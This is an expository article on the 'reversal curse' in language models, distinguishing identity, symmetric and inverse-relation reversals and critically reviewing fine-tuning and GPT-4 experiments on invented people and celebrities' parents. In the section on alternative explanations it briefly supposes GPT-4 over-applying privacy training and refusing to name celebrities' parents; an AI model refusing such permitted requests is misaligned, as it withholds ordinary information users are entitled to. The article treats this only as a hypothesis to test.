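# Identity statements, symmetric relations and inverse relations as different kinds of reversal in language models

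## The three kinds of reversal and how each can be tested

A language model trained on a fact in one order often cannot recall it when a question starts from the other end. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave this failure its name and illustrated it with the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space". A model trained on that sentence may correctly answer "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" but fail on "Who was the first woman to travel to space?", giving her name no higher probability than a random name. The failure affects facts the model has to recall from training. If the sentence is in the prompt, a model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse it.

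The sentence about Tereshkova equates a person with a description. Other experiments on the reversal curse swap the names of two spouses, or train a model on who a child's parent is and then ask who the parent's child is. These three inferences are logically different, and a model could in principle make one but not another.

### Definitions

Write R(A, B) for "A stands in the relation R to B", so that father(A, B) means that A is the father of B. The three inferences are then:

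- for an *identity statement*, from A = B to B = A;
- for a *symmetric relation*, from R(A, B) to R(B, A);
- for an *inverse pair*, from R(A, B) to S(B, A), where S is the inverse of R.

In an identity statement, a name and a description pick out the same single thing. An example is "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", which Berglund and colleagues invented for their experiment on fictitious people. They read "A is B" as A = B, so the reversal follows because identity is symmetric. This reading works only if the description fits exactly one person, as they intended for every description in the set. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reused the material and explicitly stated the requirement that each name has one description and each description one name.

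The word "is" does not always express an identity. "Uriah Hawthorne is a composer" places Hawthorne in a class with many members, so there is no identity to reverse, and a model that answers "Who is a composer?" by naming a different composer has not made a mistake.

Marriage is the textbook symmetric relation. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, write the rule as (e, r, f) ⇔ (f, r, e) and give the example of Barack and Michelle, who are married to each other. Another symmetric relation is "is a sibling of", which appears in Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024), *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*. "Brother of" is not symmetric in general, because it holds in both directions only when both siblings are male. If Tom is the brother of Anna, Anna is Tom's sister.

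An inverse pair needs two relation words, such as "parent of" and "child of". "Father of" and "son of" are not strict inverses, because a father's child may be a daughter and a son's parent may be his mother. An experimenter who uses them has to stipulate that every child in the data is a son and every parent is a father, which is possible if the people are invented.

The three kinds are nested, because identity is a symmetric relation and a symmetric relation is its own inverse. Lv and colleagues could therefore define the reversal curse once for all three, as competence with "aRb" combined with failure on "bR⁻¹a". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses "A is B" as shorthand for any learned fact that has a valid reverse question.

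Although the three kinds of reversal are nested, a learner needs different information for each. An identity statement keeps the word "is" when reversed. For a symmetric relation, the model must have learned that this particular word allows the swap, while "admires" does not. For an inverse pair, it must also have learned which word is the inverse of the first.

Research on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts in the form subject, relation, object, distinguished symmetry from inversion before the term "reversal curse" was in use. *RotatE* (2019) defines them as separate patterns. The difference matters in TransE, an older method that represents each entity as a point in space and each relation as a shift, so that h + r ≈ t for subject h and object t. TransE can easily represent an inverse, since the shift −r leads back from t to h. A symmetric relation would need both h + r = t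 and t + r = h. Adding the two equations gives r = 0, and therefore h = t, so every married person would have to be at the same point as their spouse. The survey *Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2022) accordingly lists TransE as able to model inversion but not symmetry. Language models work differently from TransE, but this example is a reason not to assume that success on one kind of reversal carries over to another.

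Papers classify relations differently, and they are least consistent about husband and wife. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Bob's wife is Alice" as a forward relation and its inverse, as it does parent and child. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lists husband and wife as an inverse pair, but counts "spouse" as symmetric, along with "friend" and "brother". "Brother" is not always symmetric, since a man can be the brother of a woman. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) refers to "the symmetric relation husband/wife" but also tests whether "wife" can be recovered as the inverse of "husband". By the definitions above, husband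 and wife are an inverse pair, because if Bob is Alice's husband, Alice is not Bob's husband. The symmetric relation is "married to" or "spouse of".

### Name order and relation word

A reverse question can differ from the training sentence in name order (which of the two names or phrases comes first in the text), in the relation word, or in both. Most of the confusion about what the reversal curse is comes from changing both at once. Zhu and colleagues designed their experiment on friends, spouses and kin around this distinction.

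| Training sentence | Question | Answer | Name order | Relation word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time" | Who is the director of "A Journey Through Time"? | Daphne Barrington | reversed | same |
| A is married to B | Who is married to A? | B | kept | same |
| A is married to B | B is married to whom? | A | reversed | same |
| A is the father of B | Who is the son of A? | B | kept | changed |
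| A is the father of B | Who is the father of B? | A | reversed | same |
| A is the father of B | B is the son of whom? | A | reversed | changed |

Name order is determined by which name appears in the question and which in the answer, not by the question's grammar. In "Who is the son of A?", the word "who" stands for B and comes first, but the model processes the name A in the question and then B in the answer. The training sentence has the same order, so this is a forward query, even though the fact it asks about, son(B, A), never occurred in training. "Who is the father of B?" reverses the order of the names but asks for the exact fact in the training sentence, using the same word, so answering it requires no knowledge about inverses.

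The marriage rows work in the same way, except that the model has no second relation word to learn. "Who is married to A?" tests the swapped fact with the names in the old order, and "B is married to whom?" tests it with the names in the new order. In an identity statement, the relation word cannot change, so reversal changes only the order.

The same sentence can be used to test the reversal of an identity statement or of an inverse relation, depending on the question that follows it. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is an identity statement if "Tom Cruise's mother" is read as a description, and its reversal is then "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother". Berglund and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", which also replaces "mother" with "son". If a model fails to answer, it may be unable to get from the second name to the first, or it may lack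 the connection between "mother" and "son", and we cannot tell which from the failure alone. *DiffER* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by filling in blanks, treats these as separate causes with separate remedies, using sentences balanced in both directions for the first and training on inverse relations for the second.

### Autoregressive and masked training

The way most language models learn gives reason to suspect name order. An autoregressive model, such as those in the GPT and Llama families, predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Training raises the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the positions t of the text. On sentences in which A always precedes B, this raises P(B | A), the probability of B given A. A reverse query depends on P(A | B), and Lv and colleagues point out that the training objective does not guarantee that P(A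 | B) will also rise. Bayes' rule gives P(A | B) from P(B | A) and the base rates of the two names, but the network does not carry out that calculation. It directly predicts what follows a text containing B, and sentences with A first do not train it to predict A there.

A masked model such as BERT learns by filling in hidden tokens, using the text on both sides of the gap. If the hidden part of "A is B" is A, the model has to recover A from B, which a reverse query also requires. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that masking did not help with reversal if the training procedure never hid A.

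Jeon and colleagues object that the usual explanation leaves out a step. In the masked training sentence, B is to the right of the gap, but in the reverse query, "B is …", it is to the left. Training on one arrangement need not carry over to the other, but they show how it can in a simplified one-layer model. In that model, B's contribution to the score of A is a product, α·Y. Y is the stored strength of the link from B to A, which does not depend on their positions, and α is the attention from the gap at one position to B at another. Masked training on the forward sentence strengthens Y, and the reverse query can use the same Y as long as enough attention reaches B. In a comparably simple autoregressive model, training on the forward sentence strengthens the link from A to B but does not change the link from B to A. The proof covers one layer and rests on assumptions about attention that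 Jeon and colleagues describe as an idealization, though they report matching signs in large models.

### Questions with several right answers

A question about someone's mother has one answer, but the inverse question, about a mother's child, may have several. Scoring alone can therefore make a model appear to fail at reversal. For example, a woman may have three children while the answer key lists only one. A model that has stored all three facts in both directions, and names one child at random, will be marked correct one third of the time when asked for her child and every time when asked for the child's mother. Symmetric relations such as "friend" and "sibling" can also have several answers, but the scoring problem is equally large in both directions.

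Experimenters handle questions with several correct answers in different ways. Kassner and colleagues rank the model's predictions and compute precision among the top m, where m is the number of correct answers to that question. Ma and colleagues avoid the problem by defining each A as paired with exactly one B, even for parents and children. Kim and colleagues train on sons and daughters and hold out fathers and mothers for half of their invented families, so that each test question has one answer. Comparing probabilities is also more robust than counting exact matches. For their descriptions, Berglund and colleagues checked whether the right name was more probable than a random one. A model that spread its probability over three siblings would still pass such a check.

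### What experimenters add to the training data

Training sets in this literature contain the forward facts and up to four other kinds of sentence, and a result means little unless we know which of those kinds were included.

Paraphrases in the same order are the most common. Berglund and colleagues gave each fact 30 wordings, all of which kept the name and description in their original order. Varied wording helps a model answer questions phrased in new ways. It gives no training in the other direction if every wording keeps the order, but ordinary paraphrases often change it. Zhu and colleagues used four templates for relations between people, all of which kept the first person first. Their templates for occupations deliberately supplied both orders by including the paraphrases "chef is the job of A" and "A works as a chef".

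Two-way examples are facts about *other* pairs, given in both directions so that the model can learn the rule. If the data contain "C is the father of D", "D is the son of C" and hundreds of similar examples, a model that has seen only "A is the father of B" about A and B has a basis for answering a question about A's son. Berglund and colleagues included some two-way examples for identity statements, reasoning that a model might learn that facts tend to appear in both orders.

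Adding the reversed statement of the tested pair itself to the training set ends the held-out test for that pair. Once the model has been trained on "B is the son of A", it can answer a question about it by recalling that sentence. A model with no grasp of inverses could do this, and the two directions could be stored in its weights as unrelated facts. This may still be a good practical remedy, since a user who wants the answer does not care how the model got it. Any experiment on real people may have the same problem, because nobody outside the developer can say which orders appeared in the web text used to train a commercial model. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions about celebrities tentative for this reason. It is also why so many of these studies use invented names, and why Kassner and colleagues, who wanted to distinguish inference from memory, trained BERT from scratch.

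The last sort adds no new fact. Ma and colleagues insert sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" or "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which don't say whom Alice married. These sentences can still change what the model learns, because every training sentence helps adjust the weights, and the second example trains the model to predict Alice's name after the word "wife".

### What experimenters hold out

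The mildest test asks for a fact from the training data in the same order but in different words. This is a necessary control rather than a test of reversal. If a model cannot answer "Who is Daphne Barrington?" after training on sentences that begin with her name, its failure to answer the reverse question is not evidence about reversal.

The central test is to hold out one direction, so that a pair occurs in training one way only, though the relation may well occur both ways for other pairs. For example, Coda-Forno and colleagues use the *Simple Reversal* data, which contain 1,000 entities and 20 relations. Each relation has its own inverse, and there are 40,000 sequences when every fact appears in both directions. They remove the reverse sequence for 200 facts, train on the remaining 39,800, and test the model on the missing 200. To answer, the model must combine a rule learned from other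 pairs with a fact it has stored about the tested pair.

Two tests can both withhold one direction of a relation but differ in which name the query gives. Zhu and colleagues withhold "B is the son of A" and then ask "Who is the son of A?", a forward query that gives A and asks for B. Coda-Forno and colleagues withhold the reverse fact and ask for it starting from B. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other without the two studies contradicting each other.

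Another test puts new entities in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues give the model a line such as "A is the father of B", with names that never occurred in training, and have it complete "B is the son of". Because the prompt states the premise, the model doesn't have to retrieve it from its weights, so the test separates applying the rule from retrieval. This limits what the test can show about the reversal curse, which occurs in retrieval. The prompts also mention only two people, so a model can answer correctly by naming the other one. Zhu and colleagues concede that such shallow matching could account for some of the correct answers.

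The most demanding test holds out the relation, so that the experiment's training data never shows it in both directions for any pair. A pretrained model may still have learned from ordinary English that "married to" allows the swap. A model trained from scratch on invented labels has no such help, and it is not obvious whether it should reverse the relation, since most relations do not reverse. It may over-reverse, which means asserting the swapped statement for a relation that does not allow it. Kassner and colleagues found a good deal of over-reversal in BERT. A test set made up only of reversible relations cannot detect this, because a model that swaps the names in every sentence would get a perfect score.

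## Fictitious people and their descriptions

Reversing an identity statement changes only the order of its two terms, so a model cannot fail the reverse query because it lacks a word for the inverse relation. Berglund and colleagues used such statements about invented people in their first experiment, and separately tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents.

### The experiment

GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions, and Berglund and colleagues randomly sorted the pairs into three subsets of 30 people each. The name-first subset contains sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The description-first subset contains sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The remaining 30 people appear in both orders. Each document is a short text about one person in one order, so the two orders never appear in the same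 document, even for these 30. Each fact has 30 paraphrases in each order used, which gives 3,600 training documents.

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on these documents, which means that they continued the training of an existing model on new text. They then tested it with ten new prompts per fact, some of them questions and some of them unfinished sentences. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. The largest model, GPT-3-175B, had these accuracies:

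| Training sentences | Query in the trained order | Query in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% (answer is a description) | 0.0% (answer is a name) |
| Description first | 96.7% (answer is a name) | 0.1% (answer is a description) |

Each row compares a query for a name with a query for a description, and exact matching is stricter for descriptions because, unlike names, they have more than one correct wording. A model might answer "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" or add "acclaimed" and "virtual reality masterpiece", and it gets no credit if its version differs from the expected one. Berglund and colleagues partly attribute the 50.0% accuracy to this. It is fairer to compare names with names, where accuracy falls from 96.7% to 0.0%, and descriptions with descriptions, where it falls from 50.0% to 0.1%. These comparisons involve different people, but the assignment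 to subsets was random.

The smallest GPT-3 model and Llama-7b also stayed near zero on reverse queries at every training setting that Berglund and colleagues tried. They also trained the smallest GPT-3 model once on a larger dataset of 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per subset and 100 paraphrases of each fact, and reverse accuracy was 0.0% for both subsets. This result is less informative than the size of the dataset suggests. In the trained order, the model scored 99.9% on description-first facts but only 9.8% on name-first facts, possibly because the more varied phrasings made exact matches rarer. The control is therefore weak for the name-first people. For the description-first people, the reverse query asks for a description, which is hard to match exactly.

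A model with zero accuracy could also have learned something, since the right name may have become more probable without becoming the most probable. To check this, Berglund and colleagues prompted the model with each description from the name-first subset in ten wordings, and compared the average log-probability of the right name with that of a randomly chosen wrong name. They made twelve comparisons, covering four model sizes with three training runs each. None showed a statistically significant difference, and in eleven the right name was on average slightly less probable than the wrong one.

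That small gap may come from the choice of wrong names. Berglund and colleagues drew them from the fine-tuning data, and if some belonged to people outside the name-first subset, the model had already learned to produce those names after a description. That would make the wrong names more likely and could hide a small gain for the right name. A side experiment with Llama-7b avoids this problem by keeping the name fixed. It used prompt tuning, which trains input vectors without changing the model's weights, on 30 wordings of the fact about Daphne Barrington. The model then predicted her name about equally well after her own description and after unrelated descriptions. This is only one fact, learned by an unusual method, but it agrees with the main result.

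GPT-3 did far better with the statement in the prompt. After three demonstrations, the models reversed it with 100% accuracy, except for the smallest, which scored 96.67% on description-first facts. A model could do this by copying the most recent name in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made copying harder by putting the entire dataset, with its many names, into the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model still reversed the facts almost perfectly, so the difficulty is specific to facts that the model has to retrieve from its weights.

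### What the added data tested

Paraphrases guard against the model storing a fact as one fixed string of words. In the discussion of the forum post that announced the paper, Berglund, Tong and colleagues described earlier work in which a fine-tuned model combined facts from separate documents only if it had seen at least ten paraphrases of each. Those paraphrases probably also varied the order of the key words. The paraphrases in the experiment on fictitious people kept the same order, so the result shows that varied wording is not enough without varied order.

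The two-way examples make up half of the documents but concern only 30 people. Repeating each person in 60 documents teaches the model those 30 facts thoroughly without giving it any more instances of the rule. The larger run raised the number of people to 100. The experiment therefore shows that 30 two-way examples, and probably 100, do not teach GPT-3 to reverse identity statements, but it does not rule out that a larger number would.

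*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) also cites the dataset's limited size, as the reason for generating 5,000 new training examples for a similar task. But in that task the description comes before the name in both training and testing, so the larger set does not test reversal.

Berglund and colleagues ran another experiment with many more examples, using instructions instead of identity statements. They trained Llama models on 1,100 instructions of the form "Answer with X when you see Y", which put the answer before the question. For 1,000 of them, the training data also included the question followed by its answer. On the other 100, accuracy stayed below 7%, which they attribute to chance. Models trained on instructions that put the question first scored above 80%. If 1,000 examples in both orders had no visible effect there, the small number of examples is unlikely to fully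 explain the result for the fictitious people.

Berglund and colleagues expect that GPT-3's original training text already contained many facts in both orders, often within one document. They add that a model may treat facts invented by GPT-4 differently from the facts in that text.

### Multiple-choice questions

The results look different if the model can see the possible answers. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, took the name-first and description-first subsets, left out the two-way examples, and fine-tuned six chat models from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families. They asked about each person in both directions, once as an open question and once with four options. For open questions they scored the share of words from the correct answer that appeared in the model's response, which is gentler on descriptions than exact matching. The ranges across the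 six models were:

| Training sentences | Question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | name | 91.5–97.4 | 65.3–74.7 |
| Name first | description | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description first | name | 4.9–11.1 | 24.2–28.2 |
| Description first | description | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 |

The open questions reproduce the reversal curse. They also suggest that the 50.0% for GPT-3 was largely due to how answers were scored, since these models score about as well at recalling descriptions as at recalling names when partial credit is given.

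When given four options, models that had learned name-first facts chose the right name for a description about 70% of the time, even though they could almost never produce it unaided. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the models grasp the equivalence of name and description but have a problem with backward recall. The evidence for the recall problem is stronger than the evidence for a grasp of equivalence, because a model can choose the right name without using symmetry. Once the names are in the prompt, it can recall each name's description in the trained order and compare it with the description in the question.

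A model trained on description-first sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" could usually name Hawthorne in answer to an open question, but it did no better than guessing when given the same description and four names to choose from. Lin and colleagues attribute this to what they call a thinking bias. In their account, the models start from names when names are available, but for these people they never learned to go from name to description.

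To test the idea, the researchers asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. Between 70.5% and 100% of the facts, depending on the model and the question, began with a name. In one case, a model that had learned about Hawthorne stated that Xavier Pendleton, another of the options, composed "Abyssal Melodies", and then chose Pendleton. The original chat models showed the same preference on questions about real celebrities. An analysis of attention in two Llama models also found that, in the middle and later layers, names influenced the answer more than descriptions did.

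The bias was hard to remove. Training for 20 passes through the data instead of 3 left accuracy near chance. Adding multiple-choice questions about other invented people improved answers about those people but not about the original ones. Lin and colleagues do not claim to know where the bias comes from and did not establish whether leading commercial models share it.

Multiple-choice tests therefore cannot replace open reverse queries. A model may score well by recalling the fact in the trained order, or score poorly on a fact it can state without being given options.

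### Later tests with Gemini

Lampinen and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the fictitious people. They compared the probability of the right name with those of three wrong ones. The prompt did not show the names, so the model could not work forward from them as Lin and colleagues' models could. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero, compared with 25% for guessing, because it preferred names it had seen as answers during training, whatever the description.

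This raises another possible explanation for the reversal curse. In name-first training, the name never follows a description. The model may connect the description with the right name, but its output may not show this because it is much more likely to produce names it was trained to produce after a description.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested whether models fail reverse queries because they lack practice at producing the names. They rearranged the data into 30 people seen in both orders, 60 seen name first and 30 seen description first. They then added 120 training examples that asked the model to output a random name from the full list, so that it practised producing all of them. The fine-tuned model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, still failed the reverse queries, even with 16 attempts at each. Picking names at random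 from the 120 would have found the right one within 16 attempts about one time in eight. Lack of practice is therefore not a sufficient explanation.

Chaudhry and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train the model to reason at length before answering. They trained it on reverse queries about 30 of the 60 name-first people and tested it on the other 30. This helped somewhat, but accuracy on a single attempt remained low, and putting the training documents in the prompt still worked best. In one successful attempt to identify a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model listed invented people one after another, recalled each one's description and rejected those that did not fit. Each step went from name to description, so the model found the answer without reversing anything it had stored. This search fails if the right name never comes up or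 if the model recalls a description incorrectly.

Fine-tuning can succeed if the training data change. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write out inferences from the training sentences and added these to the training set, which brought performance close to that of the full prompt. But their instructions asked for reversals, so the training set could include the statements that the test was meant to withhold. Chaudhry and colleagues left this method out of their own test on the fictitious people for that reason. The same limit applies to *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which adds reversed text to the training data.

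The fictitious people are also unusually isolated. The model learns one description for each, and nothing else in the data could lead it back from the description to the name. When Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on a connected set of facts about categories, with invented words in place of the real ones, it answered some reverse queries better than chance. Other statements about eagles, such as that they have wings, can support the statement that birds include eagles. Those queries also replace "include" with "are a type of", so they test inverse relations and aren't directly comparable with identity statements. Still, the results suggest that the near-zero scores come from a particularly hard case.

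All of these results come from fine-tuning, which uses far less text than a model's original training. Berglund and colleagues cite a 2023 study as evidence about original training. In it, Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated how strongly individual training examples influence a model's output, and found that examples in the same order as the query had much more influence than examples in the opposite order. Also in 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models from scratch on synthetic data, and these models also failed completely at reversal.

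### Whether English sentences reverse

In the forum post, Berglund and colleagues described their finding as "a basic failure of logical deduction". They omit the phrase from the abstract of the later version of the paper. In the introduction, they still offer it as one perspective but call it a simplification, because language models learn to predict what people write rather than what is true, so a model might have inferred the reversed fact and still not produce it.

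Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, object to framing reversal in terms of logic. They argue that the symmetry of identity is a rule of logic that sentences in natural languages rarely follow. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" makes a different point from "A physical illness is the same as a mental illness". Even "night and day" suggests a contrast, while "day and night" suggests something that never stops. A model trained on such text has learned how people use sentences, and it would be wrong for the model to swap the two halves of every sentence containing "is".

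The objection is even stronger for sentences that state no identity, such as "The apple is red". People who hear that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of a symphony probably don't apply a general rule about "A is B". They know that a symphony usually has one composer, and that "Uriah Hawthorne" is the sort of phrase that names a person. On this view, reversal depends on many separate pieces of knowledge about composers, directors and chancellors, and a model could fail because it lacks that knowledge, not because its logic is defective. Jeon and colleagues partly agree, saying that a test that swaps the names may be measuring over-reversal when the original fact does not support the swapped statement.

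These arguments apply poorly to the fictitious people, because Berglund and colleagues intended each description to denote one individual. The reverse query, such as "Who is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'?", is also ordinary English, and any difference in emphasis between the two word orders does not change who the composer is. GPT-3 answered such questions correctly 96.7% of the time when the person's description had come before the name in training. Missing knowledge about composers and directors cannot explain the reversal failure either, since the same models could reverse the statements when they appeared in the prompt.

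Whether a description fits only one person sometimes depends on its wording. In its search for the free-diver, Gemini recalled a world-champion hoverboard racer and the recipient of an Intergalactic Peace Award, but a sport can have several world champions and an award several recipients. The training data nevertheless link only one name to each description. A cautious model might not give that name as the only answer, but it should assign it a higher probability than a random name, and GPT-3 showed no sign of doing so.

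Weissweiler and colleagues allow that it may be reasonable to expect truly symmetric knowledge to reverse. Their objection is a reason not to call the result a failure of logic, and not to expect a model to reverse every sentence containing "is". It is weaker against Berglund and colleagues' other claim, which is about usage. People who write that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space often later write "the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova". A model that had learned this habit from its training text should, after seeing a new identity statement in one order, give the other order a higher probability. Berglund and colleagues base this claim on intuition rather than a corpus count, but the claim does not depend on language following the rules of logic.

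## Celebrities and their parents

In their second experiment, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4, without fine-tuning it, about real celebrities and their parents rather than invented people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's mother or father 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. The reverse question changed both the order of the names and the relation word, and a later fine-tuning experiment on the same celebrities tested the two changes separately.

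### GPT-4 and the 1,573 pairs

Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular people on the film database IMDb in June 2023 and asked GPT-4 for their parents, with questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" The reverse questions had the form "Name a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer". Both kinds of question followed the same short prompt, which included an instruction to answer "I don't know" if GPT-4 did not have the answer. It also included three worked examples, one of which had the answer "I don't know".

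The two percentages have different denominators. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the mother and father of each of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered 1,573 of the 2,000 questions correctly, or 79%. They then asked the reverse question only about those 1,573 pairs, and GPT-4 answered 33% correctly. Its accuracy at naming the parent in those pairs is 100% by construction, so the like-for-like comparison is 100% against 33%, which is wider than the gap between 79% and 33%.

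But the set favours the forward direction. If GPT-4 could name a woman's famous son but could not name her when asked for his mother, the pair was left out. Any test that selects pairs by success in one direction will tend to find a drop in the other, even in a model that is equally good at both. Asking both questions about every pair on an independent list of parents would avoid this. It would also avoid the smaller risk that GPT-4 named the wrong parent, nobody noticed, and the reverse question was scored against a wrong answer.

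Berglund and colleagues scored the reverse question leniently. GPT-4 had ten attempts to name each parent's celebrity child, sampled with some randomness, and they counted a success if any attempt named the right celebrity. This allowed for attempts in which GPT-4 correctly named a sibling instead. The chart in the paper gives a lower figure of 28%, which seems to be the average over single attempts.

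A model that has learned the names of a woman's three children and gives one at random has a one in three chance of naming the celebrity in a single attempt, and a 98% chance of doing so at least once in ten. Ten attempts raised the score only from 28% to 33%, so fewer than one pair in ten can fit this description. The calculation does not cover a model that always gives the same sibling's name. Craig Hemsworth is the father of both Chris and Liam, and a model that always answers "Chris" would fail on Liam in every attempt. But the people on the list were chosen because they are famous, so in most families the celebrity is probably the child a model would name first.

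### Other explanations for the gap

Berglund and colleagues do not know what is in GPT-4's training data, but they suppose that it mentions the celebrity before the parent more often than the other way round. If so, the result is what the reversal curse predicts. But the 33% is hard to interpret. GPT-4 may have reversed some facts, or its training data may have contained "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" and its equivalents for a third of the families, in which case it need not have reversed any. To settle such questions, Berglund and colleagues suggest searching training text for facts that occur in one direction only. Other researchers have already searched the training text of two open models, GPT-J and BLOOM, for every mention of particular people and things, and their method could find such facts.

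OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about individuals, and GPT-4 might apply this too broadly and decline to discuss celebrities' parents. A question that opens with a private person's name seems more likely to trigger a refusal than one about Tom Cruise. To check, Berglund and colleagues tested Meta's original Llama models, which had no instruction tuning or training on human feedback, and measured the probability of the correct name instead of counting answers. All the models were much better at identifying the parent than the child, so a trained reluctance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the test used pairs that GPT-4 had already answered in the forward direction, and a Llama model that knows all three of a parent's children scores lower on each name if it divides its probability among them.

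The difference in fame is harder to remove, and it does not clearly favour one direction. The forward question gives a famous name and asks for an obscure one, and the reverse question does the opposite. In the forum thread *How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse*, one commenter predicted that people would find the reverse question *easier*, since many who could never produce the name Mary Lee Pfeiffer might recognise it. By the same reasoning, more people might know who was born in Ulm than where Einstein was born. This is a guess about people, made without data, but it is a fair reply to the claim that the parents' obscurity obviously explains the result. A language model could still do worse when given an obscure name as the cue if few training documents begin with that name.

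Berglund and colleagues warn that slight changes to the prompt's wording could raise GPT-4's accuracy, so the 33% is not a fixed limit on what the model could recall.

### Separating name order from the relation word

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, used 1,513 of the celebrity pairs to fine-tune LLaMA-7B, one of the original Llama models. They trained four versions of it, each on a single sentence form. The forms cross the two changes that the GPT-4 test had combined (A is the celebrity and B the parent):

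| Name order | "Father" or "mother" | "Child" |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity first | A's father is B | A is B's child |
| Parent first | B is A's father | B's child is A |

No training set contained any pair in both orders, so the models had no two-way examples beyond what Llama had learned from ordinary text. After 30 passes through the data, Guo and colleagues asked each model eight questions about every pair. Four gave the celebrity's name and four gave the parent's. Within each group, two used "father" or "mother" and two used "child", with slightly different wording, as in "Who is A's father?" and "A's father is whom?" The accuracies, in percent, were as follows, with both wordings in each cell:

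| Training sentence | Celebrity given, "father/mother" | Celebrity given, "child" | Parent given, "father/mother" | Parent given, "child" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's father is B | 99.7, 99.8 | 92.5, 94.0 | 2.4, 9.7 | 6.8, 6.2 |
| A is B's child | 79.4, 62.9 | 98.6, 98.9 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.1, 1.4 |
| B is A's father | 6.5, 2.8 | 2.3, 2.0 | 98.7, 94.2 | 98.4, 98.6 |
| B's child is A | 1.3, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.8 | 99.3, 98.2 | 98.9, 99.3 |

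Accuracy drops when a question reverses the order of the names, even if it keeps the relation word used in training. A model trained on "A's father is B" answered "Whose child is A?" correctly 92.5% of the time, but "Whose father is B?" only 9.7% of the time. Every query in the trained name order scored above 60%, while those in the opposite order all scored below 10%.

Guo and colleagues identify the cause of the low scores in the second row, 79.4% and 62.9%. "A is B's child" does not specify whether B is the mother or the father, so the model has to guess when asked for one of them. The size of the drop fits this explanation. If the 1,513 pairs come from at most 1,000 celebrities, at least 513 celebrities appear with both parents, and a model that chose between the two at random would score at most 66%. First names such as "Mary" would help it do better. The scores are low because the training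 sentence omits the parent's sex, not because the model has difficulty with inverse relations.

Guo and colleagues conclude that language models understand the relation between "father" and "child" well enough for the wording to have a negligible effect. (They call the relation symmetric, though by the definitions used here it is an inverse pair.) Their results are better evidence that the wording has little effect than that the models understand the relation. In the fine-tuning data, each celebrity is paired with only one or two names, and most parents presumably with one. A model could therefore ignore the relation word, give a name paired with the one in the question, and still do well on nearly every query in the trained order. Two of the training forms encourage this. In "A is B's child" and "B is A's father", the relation word comes after both names, so the model has to predict the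 second name before the relation word appears.

A question with a false premise would show whether the model understood the relation or merely linked the names. If a model trained on "A's father is B" were asked "Who is A's child?", it would answer B if it had merely linked the names, but not if it understood the relation. Guo and colleagues did not include such a question. Their experiment shows that the change from "father" to "child" does not prevent recall, but it leaves open whether the model inferred the inverse relation.

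They also tried having the models reason in steps before answering. For each of the 32 combinations of model and question, they wrote five worked examples that state a fact in the form used in training and then restate it in another form, as in "A's father is B. B's child is A." The examples helped when the question used a different relation word but kept the names in the same order. The score of the model trained on "A's father is B" rose from 92.5% to 99.9% on "Whose child is A?" The examples did not help when the question reversed the names. The same model scored 5.8% on "Who is B's child?", compared with 6.2% without the examples, and the two models trained on "child" stayed below 2% on all their reverse queries.

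These prompts fail because, to answer "Who is B's child?", the model has to begin by writing "A's father is B", which starts with the name it is looking for. Guo and colleagues say the prompts draw out the upper bound of the model's reasoning ability. That claim is too strong, because the prompts teach the model one fixed step and not how to search, whereas Chaudhry and colleagues' Gemini model found some answers by searching through candidates.

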